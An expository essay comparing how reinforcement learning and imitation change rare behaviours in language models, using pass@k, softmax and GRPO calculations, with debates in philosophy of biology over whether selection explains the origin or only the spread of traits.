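# Does selection explain the origin of learned behaviours in machine learning, or only their spread?

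## What is meant by the origin and the spread of a learned behaviour

Machine learning systems get their behaviour from training, which gradually changes the numbers inside a model so that some outputs become more likely and others less likely. Saying that training caused a behaviour is ambiguous. Training may have taken a behaviour that the model already showed occasionally and made it common, or it may have produced one that the model did not show before.

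Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public program code, on 164 hand-written programming exercises. One exercise was to write a function that unscrambles text in which each group of three characters has been rotated by one place. A single attempt passed the tests about once in 200 times (probability 0.005). If further training had raised this to 200 in 200, the behaviour would have *spread*, because training would have made common a function that Codex could already produce. If Codex had instead found no right answer in as many attempts as anyone could practically run, and had found one regularly after training, then training would seem to have given it a behaviour that it lacked, and the question would be about the behaviour's *origin*. Philosophers of biology draw a similar distinction when they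 argue about whether natural selection creates traits or only sorts the ones that variation supplies.

### The basic vocabulary of training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. The Codex model above had twelve billion of them. A language model takes text divided into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

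The *loss* measures how badly the outputs fit the data. In text prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, summed over the text. A token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds 6.9. The *gradient* gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. A training step changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and a training run repeats this step thousands of times or more.

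*Pretraining* does this on an enormous body of text, which gives the model its command of language and most of its general knowledge. *Supervised fine-tuning* uses the same loss on a smaller set of examples that show what the trainers want, typically questions with good answers. If another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the answers, this is called *distillation*. In all three, the target text is already in the data, so a behaviour can enter the model from outside, because the model can train on an answer it would never have written.

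In *reinforcement learning*, the model learns from responses it generates itself instead of copying given text. A scoring rule gives each complete response, or *rollout*, a number called the *reward*, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the gradient is the same as in text prediction, except that the reward weights each generated response. Much of the current dispute concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer to a maths problem or a coding task is right. Researchers compare the result with the *base model*, the model as it was before the training stage under study. Since reinforcement learning works only on what the model itself produces, it is hard to see how it could create a behaviour that the model never produces.

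### Why zero probability is the wrong test

"First appearance" can mean the first time a model produces a behaviour, the point at which the model can be expected to produce it within a stated number of attempts, or the formation of the internal mechanism behind it. People don't distinguish these in everyday talk, but in a network they can occur thousands of training steps apart.

Production at all looks like the natural test of whether a behaviour is new: if the base model gives it zero probability and the trained model does not, training originated it. For language models this test almost never separates anything. The last step of the calculation is a function called softmax, which turns the network's raw scores for the tokens into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

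$$p(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i*. A power of *e* is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero, though it can be very small. If each token in a 1,000-token response had a probability of 1/2, the response would have a probability of about 1 in 10^301. Even an untrained network with random parameters therefore "contains" every proof short enough to fit in its output, in the literal sense that it gives each one a probability above zero.

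For this reason Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls literal support (the set of outputs with a probability above zero) "usually the wrong distinction". His argument assumes a fixed vocabulary, finite scores and no hard exclusions when the model writes, and the last assumption often fails in practice. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) describes how two popular sampling methods, top-k and nucleus sampling, exclude unlikely tokens and redistribute their probability among the rest. Chen and colleagues used nucleus sampling for Codex, keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Such a setting does produce true zeros, but the user can reverse it, and it would be odd to say that a behaviour originates whenever someone changes the setting.

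So "absent" has to mean "not found in a stated number of attempts, sampled in a stated way". The *origin* of a behaviour is then the change that takes the model from practically never showing it to showing it within that number of attempts. *Spread* is an increase in how often the model shows a behaviour that it already shows at least sometimes.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

The usual measure of reach is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a single problem with success probability *s* per attempt, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is $(1-s)^k$, and therefore

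$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k$$

For the unscrambling exercise, *s* is 0.005. Pass@1 is 0.5%, pass@100 is 39%, and pass@256 is about 72%, because the chance that all 256 attempts fail is 0.995^256, or about 0.277. With 1,000 attempts, at least one success is almost certain. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states.

In practice nobody knows *s*, so Chen and colleagues generate *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the fraction of all possible selections of *k* samples that include at least one correct sample, which is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With one correct sample among 200, half of all selections of 100 include it, so the estimate of pass@100 is 50%. Putting 1/200 into the simpler formula instead gives 39%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

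A run of failures cannot prove that a model lacks a behaviour, but it can put an upper bound on the success rate. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Invisible Leash?* that after no success in 8,192 independent attempts, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.00037, or 1 in 2,700. Their study also shows how much the results depend on the number of attempts. They compared a distilled base model of 1.5 billion parameters with ProRL, the same model after lengthy RLVR. The table gives pass@k on a set of puzzles called "dice" and on a set in which the solver must colour a network of 20 points so that no two connected points share a colour.

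| Attempts per puzzle | Dice, base | Dice, ProRL | Colouring, base | Colouring, ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% | 0% | 88% |
| 8 | 2% | 92% | 2% | 100% |
| 32 | 10% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| 256 | 36% | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 86% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The base model also solved every dice puzzle when given 8,192 attempts. It solved none in four attempts, so someone who allows only four would say that training originated the ability to solve them. Someone who allows 8,192 would say that the same training run only spread that ability.

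This makes the difference between origin and spread one of degree, but the distinction is still worth keeping because the degrees are so far apart. Success rates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 10^301 are both "rare", but a reward can act only on the first behaviour, because the second will in practice never appear. The dice puzzles do show that any claim about origin must state the budget.

### When the mechanism forms

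Pass@k can count a lucky guess as a solution, because graders often check the final answer and ignore the reasoning. Wu and colleagues warn that even infrequent false acceptances can affect the count at large numbers of attempts. When few answers are possible, random guessing is likely to succeed. With 113 possible answers, for example, it finds the right one within 256 attempts about 90% of the time.

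That number comes from an experiment that timed a behaviour and its mechanism separately. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network that underlies most language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. By about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network had memorised the training pairs but still failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after roughly 10,000 epochs. This delayed jump is called *grokking*.

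Nanda and colleagues then analysed how the trained network adds. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle and combines the rotations, much as one adds hours on a clock face, using only five frequencies of rotation. They deleted those five frequencies from the output of earlier snapshots and measured how much worse the network did on its training pairs. The damage grew steadily between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, so the network was relying more and more on the circular method, even though the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. That loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps pulling parameters towards zero, was removing the memorised answers.

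The different senses of first appearance therefore have different dates in the same network. Some answers to unseen pairs are correct from the start, since an untrained network picking more or less at random would get about 79 of the 8,939 right. The mechanism forms gradually over some 8,000 epochs, and reliable success on the first attempt comes at around epoch 10,000. On the training pairs, the order is reversed. The network answers them correctly from memory by epoch 1,400, and the circular method later takes over without visibly changing the outputs.

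How far this carries over to larger models is less clear. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, measures of this kind usually depend on a full analysis of the finished mechanism, which researchers then apply to earlier snapshots. No such analysis exists for most behaviours of large language models. However, *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that the mechanism came before the behaviour in all 15 combinations of language model and task that it examined. The size of the gap depended on the behavioural test. Exact copying of a sequence from earlier in the text took 1.27 times as much training time to appear as the mechanism did, while the general ability to use earlier text appeared at almost the same time as the mechanism.

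An internal trace is also weaker evidence than a working mechanism. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) describes a network that had a measurable internal signal about the content of a task while its accuracy on new cases was still near the floor, and states that "behaviour measures expression, not availability". The paper does not treat the signal as showing when any mechanism formed, and that caution seems right. Reach is still the sense of origin that researchers can measure on almost any model, and evidence about mechanisms is most useful where counting successes cannot distinguish a method from a lucky guess.

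### Three candidate answers

One answer is that training only spreads behaviours the base model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that current RLVR elicits no fundamentally new reasoning patterns and that the trained models stay within the bounds of their base models. Moving probability towards responses that the base model already gives is commonly called *sharpening*. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) also supports this answer. It found that a better way of sampling responses from a base model, without further training, gave single-attempt results on a par with those of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, on tests of mathematics, coding and science.

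Others hold that training also creates new behaviours. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that, after reinforcement learning in stages, a model came to solve every problem in one family of puzzles. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on sub-tasks it can already solve builds longer chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

The answer may also depend on the kind of training and on what one means by origin. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, finds that reinforcement learning does more than amplify existing behaviours but does not dependably produce new methods. It reports that new capabilities appear most reliably when the base model is neither near-random nor near-perfect at the task. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, similarly suggest that reinforcement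 learning sharpens existing behaviour where the base model already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour at the edge of its competence.

The kind of training affects the numbers. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same maths problems, using supervised fine-tuning in one run and reinforcement learning in another. On the Minerva benchmark, with one attempt per question, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 41% and the fine-tuned model 36%. With 256 attempts, the base model reached 63%, the fine-tuned model 67%, and the model trained by reinforcement learning 55%.

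## What natural selection is said to explain

Philosophers of biology agree that natural selection makes useful traits common. Since the 1980s they have disagreed about whether it also helps explain how those traits arose, and whether it can explain why a particular animal has its traits.

### Sober's argument

The philosopher Elliott Sober started the debate in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with the example of a classroom in which every child reads at third-grade level. One could explain this by describing how each child learned to read, or by pointing out that the school admits only children who already read at that level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, does. Without the rule, Sam would read just as well, but he would have some classmates who couldn't read at that level.

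Sober claims that natural selection works like the admission rule. Martínez and Moya (2011), in *Natural Selection and Multi-Level Causation*, quote him as writing that selection "does not explain why I have an opposable thumb". Inheritance explains that. In his view, the only facts about an individual that selection can explain are that it survived and how well it reproduced.

The two explanations of the classroom follow a distinction made by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In a *developmental* (or transformational) explanation, a group changes because its members change. In Lamarck's theory, for example, giraffes as a group get longer necks because each giraffe stretches its own. In a *variational* explanation, the members can stay as they are, and the group changes because some kinds of member leave more offspring than others. Levins and Lewontin, in *Organism as the Subject and Object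 of Evolution* (1985), call the evolution of living things the only known variational process in history. They also say that in transformational theories the forces of change are internal to the members, and the outside world only sets them going. Sober uses the distinction more broadly, because a child who learns to read changes largely through a teacher's efforts.

In a 1995 reply to his critics, Sober made the argument more exact with a family tree of organisms that each have one parent. Organism 2 has trait B and leaves no offspring. Organism 3 has trait G and leaves two, organisms 4 and 5, which inherit G. Does selection for G explain why organism 4 has G rather than B? Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, breaks Sober's answer into steps, including one that the philosopher Joel Pust added to make the argument valid:

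1. Selection for G helps explain why organism 4 has G rather than B only if organism 4 would have had B under selection for B.
2. Organism 4 could not have had any parent other than organism 3.
3. Under selection for B, organism 3 would either have left no offspring or have left offspring with the same traits as its actual ones.
4. So under selection for B, organism 4 would either not exist or still have G.
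5. So selection for G does not help explain why organism 4 has G rather than B.

Another premise extends this to every trait and system of inheritance, including organisms with two parents and traits that depend on many genes.

Sober's conclusion depends on the words "rather than B". He compares the case to ordering in a restaurant, where his sweet tooth explains why he has a dessert in front of him, but not why it is cake rather than ice cream. Birch rejects Sober's conclusion, but he thinks one objection to it fails. The objection is that selection kept organism 4's ancestors alive, and without them organism 4 wouldn't exist to have any traits. Birch replies that, by the same reasoning, if human ancestors also benefited from having an appendix, the usefulness of the appendix would explain why people have opposable thumbs.

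### Neander's reply

In papers from 1988 and 1995, Karen Neander replied that Sober had overlooked how one round of selection affects the next. In *single-step selection*, every round of variation and selection starts afresh, as when someone tosses a coin many times. In *cumulative selection*, each round starts from the result of the previous one. Her example is a lottery in which seven numbers, each between 1 and 30, must match. On average, a player who draws all seven at random each time needs about 22 billion draws, while one who keeps each correct number and redraws only the others needs fewer than 80.

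The biological version has three forms of a gene, G1, G2 and G3, each slightly better for its carrier than the one before. G2 can easily mutate into G3, but G1 can't do so as easily. Suppose that one in 100 million copies of G2 mutates into G3 in each generation. With one carrier of G2, the chance that G3 appears in the next generation is 1 in 100 million. Once selection has spread G2 to a million carriers, the chance is about 1 in 100. So selection made the first G3 about a million times more likely to appear in the next generation, before any G3 existed for it to favour. This is why Neander thought that selection helps determine "which new phenotypes and genotypes will emerge" (a phenotype is an organism's observable traits, and a genotype its genes).

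A fuller calculation shows how much of this is due to selection. It assumes a population of a million asexual organisms and a trait that needs three mutations in a fixed order, each with a chance of 1 in 100 million per birth. The table gives the approximate wait for the first organism with all three mutations.

| Organisms with one or two of the mutations | Wait in generations |
|---|---|
| Die, so that all three mutations must occur in one birth | 10^18 |
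| Survive, but have no advantage | around 10^8 |
| Gain a 1% advantage with each mutation | around 16,000 |

The top figure is one divided by the product of the three chances and the million births. In the middle case, each mutation turns up about once in 100 generations. Without an advantage, each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of taking over the population by luck, so the wait for one that does is about 100 million generations. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because an organism with one mutation can acquire the next before its descendants take over. With a 1% advantage, about one copy in 50 escapes early extinction, so a successful one arises about every 5,000 generations and needs a little under 3,000 more to spread. Two such steps take nearly 16,000 generations, and the last mutation then appears within about another hundred.

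Most of the difference between the top and bottom rows therefore comes from inheritance, which cuts the wait by a factor of ten billion even when selection ignores the intermediate forms. Selection cuts it by a further factor of about 6,000. Popular illustrations tend to merge the two effects. The best-known one, which Richard Dawkins published in 1986, involves reaching a 23-letter line from *Hamlet* by changing letters at random. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, calculates that at one guess per second, drawing the whole line afresh each time would take about 10^25 years, while keeping correct letters in place would reduce this to about ten minutes, even if they had to be found in order. The slow search neither selects partial matches nor keeps them. Still, 6,000 is a large factor, and Neander's argument requires only that selection of the intermediates makes the finished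 trait more likely to arise.

Her argument applies only where there is a path of workable intermediates. Arthur illustrates this with the game of turning one word into another one letter at a time. HEAD can become TAIL through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, but some pairs of words have no such chain between them, so selection cannot get from one to the other. The changes must also not undo earlier gains faster than new ones accumulate. Arthur calls this limit the *error threshold*, and above it a cumulative search is no better than a random one.

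Cumulative selection also requires new variation between rounds. If gravel is poured through a series of ever finer sieves, the stones that reach the bottom are the same ones the finest sieve alone would have let through. Arthur, following Neander, does not count this as cumulative selection, however many sieves there are.

### Why a trait arose, and why this animal has it

There is now little dispute about whether selection explains the origin of traits. As Arthur notes, Sober agreed with Neander that cumulative selection is the basic mechanism by which adaptations arise from random variation. Birch says that defenders of the negative view, the usual name for Sober's position, can accept that selection explains why a *type* of trait arose in a population, but they deny that it explains why a particular individual has that trait. For example, an explanation of how opposable thumbs arose among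 primates can be complete without explaining why Sober has them rather than lacks them.

The literature often conflates the two questions. Martínez and Moya say the negative view reduces selection to a filter for variants that arose by other means, and they defend selection's creative role against that view. The philosopher Casey Helgeson agrees that "filter" describes selection poorly, but he doesn't think Sober's argument ever relied on that description. Helgeson's *What selection can and cannot explain* (2013) argues that Bence Nanay, a prominent critic of Sober, doesn't address Sober's actual position for this sort of reason.

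Critics had complained that Sober needs the contestable metaphysical claim, in step 2, that an organism could not have had different parents. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, replies that these critics need some metaphysics too. To show that selection explains why this organism has G rather than B, they must describe a different history in which *this very organism* has B, and then say what makes it the same organism.

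In everyday cases, continuity over time answers that question. Helgeson took the subway to work and arrived at 9:00; had he walked, he would have arrived at 9:30. Nobody doubts that the imagined walker is Helgeson, because he already exists in the past that the two histories share. In an evolutionary case, the histories divide before the organism's birth. If one traces an organism with B back through the imagined history, one reaches its birth before the point where the two histories meet, so continuity cannot show that it is the organism one started with. Helgeson concludes that Sober's critics must either supply a theory of identity or admit that they are answering a different question, such as why the organism has G at all.

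Birch grants Sober's claim about parents but argues against step 1. His counterexample is a dark moth whose parents both carried the gene for dark colouring. The parents' genes surely help explain why the moth is dark rather than pale. But suppose birds eat pale moths so reliably that pale parents would never have lived to breed. Then if the moth's parents had carried the pale gene, the moth would not have been pale, because it would never have existed. The standard in step 1 would therefore make the parents' genes irrelevant to the moth's colour, which is absurd.

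Birch prefers a test from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which is to take the most plausible story in which the individual has the other trait and look for where it departs from the actual one. If an insect resembles a stick, the most plausible story in which it resembles a leaf needs different mutations among its ancestors and also different selection, since the actual selection would have removed intermediates that only partly resembled a leaf. By this test, selection is relevant to why the insect has the trait it does. This seems a fair objection to step 1, though it persuades only someone who accepts Strevens's test. Helgeson adds that Birch still needs to explain why the leaf-like insect counts as the same insect.

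### What mutation tends to supply

Neander's argument concerns where variation starts. Selection spreads G2, and mutation then works on G2. The variants that mutation tends to produce from there matter just as much. The usual view in the twentieth century was that mutation rates are too low to steer evolution, because selection easily overcomes such a weak pressure. In *Bias in the introduction of variation as an orienting factor in evolution* (2001), Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus showed that this reasoning holds for variants already in a population, but that mutation rates can steer evolution when the variants have yet to arise. Biologists call this effect *introduction bias*.

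Suppose that a population of a million could improve in either of two ways. Variant X gives an advantage of 1% and arises once in 10 million births. Variant Y gives 2% but arises once in a billion births. A new favourable mutation escapes early extinction with a probability of about twice its advantage, so the rate at which each variant gets established is roughly

$$\text{population size} \times \text{mutation rate} \times 2 \times \text{advantage}$$

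This comes to 0.002 per generation for X and 0.00004 for Y. X is therefore 50 times as likely as Y to be established first, although Y is better. In a population of a trillion bacteria, many copies of both would arise in every generation, and Y would usually outcompete X. The bias matters most where variation is scarce, which is also where questions about origin are hardest.

There is evidence for this in real organisms. Some single-letter changes in DNA, called transitions, happen more often than others, called transversions. Stoltzfus and David McCandlish reported in 2017 that, among adaptive changes that had evolved independently at least twice, transitions are also much more common than one would expect if mutation rates had no effect.

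Selection can in turn affect which mutations arise. Martínez and Moya adopt the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's idea that past selection channels variation, because the mutations a gene can undergo depend on its structure, which is a product of its history. "Selection or variation?" is therefore often a poor way to ask where a trait came from. In the example above, selection explains why the population ended up with X or Y rather than neither, and the difference in mutation rates mostly explains why it was X rather than Y.

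### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Sober also distinguished the traits that selection makes common from the traits that cause their bearers to succeed. His example was a toy, a closed tube with several levels, each with smaller holes than the one above. The tube contains balls of different sizes, and all balls of one size have the same colour. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which are green, reach the bottom. There was *selection of* green balls, because they got through, but *selection for* smallness only, because colour made no difference to whether a ball fell through a hole.

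"Selection of" thus describes an effect and "selection for" a cause, and one can distinguish them by asking what would happen if size and colour did not go together. A small red ball would reach the bottom and a large green one would not. Jerry Fodor later based an argument against Darwinism on the fact that two properties can go together in this way. According to Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Fodor's difficulty was that "selection for" creates an *opaque context*, in which swapping one description for another of the same things can make a true statement false. This happens with causal statements generally, including those about the balls, and one can find out which statement is true by considering cases like the small red ball.

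The same distinction applies to a model that learns from rewards. A program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem also rewards the wording, length and layout of the responses that get it right. If all the successful responses happen to begin by restating the problem, that habit can become common whether or not it helped. An observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the program was rewarding responses for restating the problem.

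### Skinner's pigeons and what reward supplies

The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that learning was literally selection. His paper *Selection by Consequences* (1981) describes the same kind of causation at three levels. Natural selection shapes species, reinforcement shapes an individual's behaviour during its life, and a further kind of selection shapes cultural practices. At the individual level, an animal behaves in varied ways, and the behaviours followed by food or another reward become more frequent. Skinner's view contradicts that of Levins and Lewontin, who found no variational process outside the evolution of organisms.

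Skinner's account was cumulative from early on. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he explained how to train a pigeon to peck a particular spot. The trainer first gives food when the bird turns slightly towards the spot, then only when it moves closer, then only when its head is near, and finally only when its beak touches the spot. This procedure, called *shaping*, corresponds to the bottom row of the table above, with a trainer who rewards the intermediates. Skinner noted that the probability of pecking the spot could be zero at the outset. A trainer who waited for the first peck before giving any food might therefore wait indefinitely.

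John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag thought that Skinner had neglected where behaviours come from. In 1948 Skinner had given hungry pigeons food at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and most of them developed odd routines, such as turning in circles. He thought these routines arose by accident. If a bird happened to be turning when food arrived, it turned more, which made it more likely to be turning the next time food arrived. Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment in *The "superstition" experiment* (1971) and recorded what the birds did throughout each interval. The birds turned and wandered mainly early in the interval, when food was unlikely. Late in the interval, nearly all of them pecked.

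Accidental reward could not easily explain this, because early in training the birds tended to have their heads in the food opening when food came. Pecking then replaced that behaviour, although food had seldom followed a peck. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that a theory of learning needs *principles of variation*, which describe what an animal does in a given situation before reward has changed its behaviour, as well as principles of selection. They argued that reward works mainly by eliminating behaviours that are less closely associated with food. Pecking is explained by the principles of variation, since a pigeon that expects food pecks. This closely resembles introduction bias, because in both cases one has to know which variants tend to appear before one can say what selection contributed.

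Not all learning fits the pattern, either. Arthur counts neural networks as a case of cumulative selection, but he hesitates to call the process learning, and remarks that nobody learns French by speaking gibberish to French people until they reply. People learn it largely by copying, so the words come from outside the learner, as in pretraining.

### Dretske and the learner that persists

Fred Dretske accepted Sober's conclusion about natural selection but argued that learning is different. Helgeson lists earlier work by Dretske among the ideas behind Sober's argument. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske separates two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* sets off a movement, as when a drop in temperature makes a thermostat switch on the furnace. A *structuring cause* explains why the trigger has that effect. In this example, it is the electrician who wired the thermostat.

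Some moths dive when they hear the ultrasonic cry of a hunting bat. In Dretske's view, natural selection explains why so many moths are now wired to do this, but an individual moth has the wiring because of its genes, and would have it even if there had been no bats in its lifetime. By contrast, the wiring of a rat that has learned to press a bar when a tone sounds changed during its life, because the tone had been a sign that pressing would bring food. The history of reward therefore explains why that particular rat presses the bar.

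Helgeson's point about continuity supports Dretske here. If the experimenter had rewarded something else, the rat would clearly still have been the same rat, because both histories share a past in which it was already alive. It would not have pressed the bar, however, so the case meets even the strict standard in step 1 of Sober's argument. With a neural network, researchers can actually run both histories by training two copies of the base model with different rewards, and then compare the results.

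This answers Sober's objection about individuals, provided that training changes the individual. If a company trained 20 models and released the best, its choice would explain why customers get a good model but not how that model became good, as in Sober's classroom. But a single training run changes the model itself, as a school would change Sam by keeping him and teaching him.

Reward can explain why a learner now succeeds without explaining the origin of what it learned. If reward had made Codex reliable at the unscrambling exercise, it would explain why this model, which used to fail nearly always, now succeeds. The same model persists through the change, and the case meets all of Dretske and Helgeson's requirements. But reward would have played no part in producing the first correct function, so it would still explain only spread. Dretske's rat is similar. It could already hear the tone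 and move its paw before training, and reward connected the two. The connection may well be new, but the account does not explain where those two abilities came from.

The pigeon that learns to peck a spot also persists, yet reward does help explain the origin of its pecking, because the trainer rewarded the intermediate movements and the bird retained them, so each new attempt began closer to the spot. This can also work without a persisting individual, as in Neander's example of genes, where the organisms die in every generation and only the lineage continues.

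The order of events also limits both explanations. Food for pecking the spot arrives after the first peck, so it can't explain that peck, just as selection for G3 can't explain the first G3. Only food that the bird received earlier, for doing something else, can explain the first peck.

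## What one training update does to a rare behaviour

A neural network's training rule determines exactly how much an update changes the probability of a response, so one can calculate how training affects a behaviour the model rarely shows. The effect depends heavily on whether the model is trained to imitate a demonstration or is rewarded only after producing the response itself.

### Imitation and reward compared

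Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a prompt, the wanted one with score $z_1$ and another with score $z_0$. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the probability *p* of the wanted response depends only on the gap between them, $z_1 - z_0$. A small increase in the gap raises *p* by *p*(1−*p*) times that increase. The *learning rate*, *a*, sets how far an update moves the scores.

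In imitation, someone supplies the wanted response as a demonstration, and the loss is −log *p*. Raising $z_1$ a little lowers this loss at the rate 1−*p*, and lowering $z_0$ does the same. One update therefore raises $z_1$ by *a*(1−*p*) and lowers $z_0$ by as much, so the gap grows by 2*a*(1−*p*). Multiplying by *p*(1−*p*) gives the growth of *p*, and dividing that by *p* gives its relative growth, which is

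$$2a(1-p)^2$$

With reward, nobody supplies the response. The model earns 1 when it gives the wanted response and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is simply *p*. Raising $z_1$ increases this at the rate *p*(1−*p*), the gap grows by 2*ap*(1−*p*) per update on average, and the relative growth of *p* is

$$2ap(1-p)^2$$

The two rates differ by a factor of *p*. When the model samples the wanted response, the reward update is identical to the imitation update. But only a fraction *p* of samples are the wanted response, and the others receive no reward and leave the model unchanged.

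This matters a great deal for rare responses and very little for common ones. The table gives the time it takes to raise *p* to one half, assuming that training smoothly follows the average update.

| Starting probability | Time by imitation | Time by reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.5/*a* | 6.6/*a* |
| 1 in 100 | 2.8/*a* | 54/*a* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.0/*a* | 506/*a* |
| 1 in a million | 7.4/*a* | 500,000/*a* |

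With a learning rate *a* of 0.1, a response that starts at one in a million needs about 70 updates to become common by imitation and about five million by reward. Under imitation, a rare response doubles about every 0.35/*a* updates. Under reward, the first doubling takes 250,000/*a* updates, half of the total, and 90% of the updates have passed by the time the response reaches 1 in 100,000. The success rate under reward would therefore barely change for a very long time and then rise suddenly, even though the update rule stayed the same.

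The factor of *p* doesn't depend on there being only two responses. For any model, the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

If only one response earns the reward, the left side is the average reward update and $\nabla \log p$ is the imitation update. Reward therefore moves the parameters in the same direction as a demonstration of that response, but only $p$ times as far.

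This assumes that only the complete response earns a reward. A response with a probability of about one in a million might consist of 20 choices, each with its own pair of scores, that the model initially gets right half the time. If only a response with all 20 right earns a reward, raising its probability to one half takes more than 100,000/*a*. If each right choice earns its own reward, it takes about 17/*a*, nearly as fast as imitating the whole response. This is cumulative selection within a single model. Every rollout now provides some information, since about ten of its choices are right from the start.

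More general results agree with the two-response calculation. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, for softmax models trained on expected reward, gradient ascent can stay in a poor region for a number of updates proportional to the number of possible actions. A model that starts with *K* equally likely responses gives each a probability of 1/*K*, so a wait of about 1/*p* updates is about *K* updates. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) simulated a single repeated decision, and a learner that started with a bad set of probabilities spent about eight million updates near an inferior choice.

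The same simulation went much faster with an *entropy bonus*, a term added to the objective that favours spreading probability more evenly across responses. The bonus raises the probability of rare responses whether they are good or bad. In biological terms, it works more like a higher mutation rate than like stronger selection, so it is odd to credit its effect to reward.

### Waiting for the first success

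Real training also works from a limited number of samples, which the average update doesn't show. Suppose that each step generates 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 prompts. If the wanted behaviour has a probability of 0.001 in every rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in a step is $1-0.999^{768}$, or about 54%. At a probability of 0.000001, the chance is about 0.08%, so the first success will take around 1,300 steps to appear, and until then reward can't favour the behaviour.

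In the meantime, the update's effect depends on the algorithm. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies each sampled response's gradient by the reward it earned, so a batch in which every reward is zero leaves the model unchanged. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, studied this in a simulated auction where bids below a threshold win nothing. With a standard random initialisation, most runs started at zero reward and stayed there. Some versions of the algorithm subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the usual reward, which makes the update non-zero even when all the rewards are zero. Kumar and colleagues point out that such updates needn't push the learner towards winning bids, because the samples contain no information about where those are.

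They also found that learners could lose a behaviour they already had. In one setting, all three runs of a more elaborate algorithm improved, then fell to almost no reward and stayed there for the rest of training. An update had moved most of the bids below the threshold, and winning bids were then too rare to reverse the change. The learner could still win in principle, but it had to find winning bids again without guidance.

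GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the formula for the resulting *advantage*, the number by which GRPO weights a rollout's gradient:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation} + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If all 16 rollouts for a prompt succeed, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. GRPO can therefore learn only from prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

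If one rollout among 16 succeeds, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The successful rollout has an advantage of (15/16)/0.242, or about 3.9, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. If eight of the 16 succeeded, each success would have an advantage of 1. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to a rare success, which partly makes up for its rarity.

How much GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up the growth of a rare behaviour depends on the group size. Rad and colleagues model training as a smooth process in which the standard deviation takes its exact value for the current success rate, so a success with a probability of one in a million has an advantage of about 1,000. In a group of *G* rollouts, however, the largest possible advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$. At very low success rates, GRPO with 16 rollouts is therefore only about 3.9 times as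 fast as training on the plain reward with the same learning rate, and a factor of 1,000 would require a group of about a million. The smooth model is useful for behaviours that regularly appear in the samples, but it greatly overstates how quickly a nearly absent one will grow.

Rad and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that RLVR cannot create ways of answering that start with a probability of zero. This is true in their model, because the equations multiply the change in each type of response by its present share. But a softmax model gives every response a probability above zero, so the result, taken literally, never applies. In practice, it concerns how long training takes to sample a rare response.

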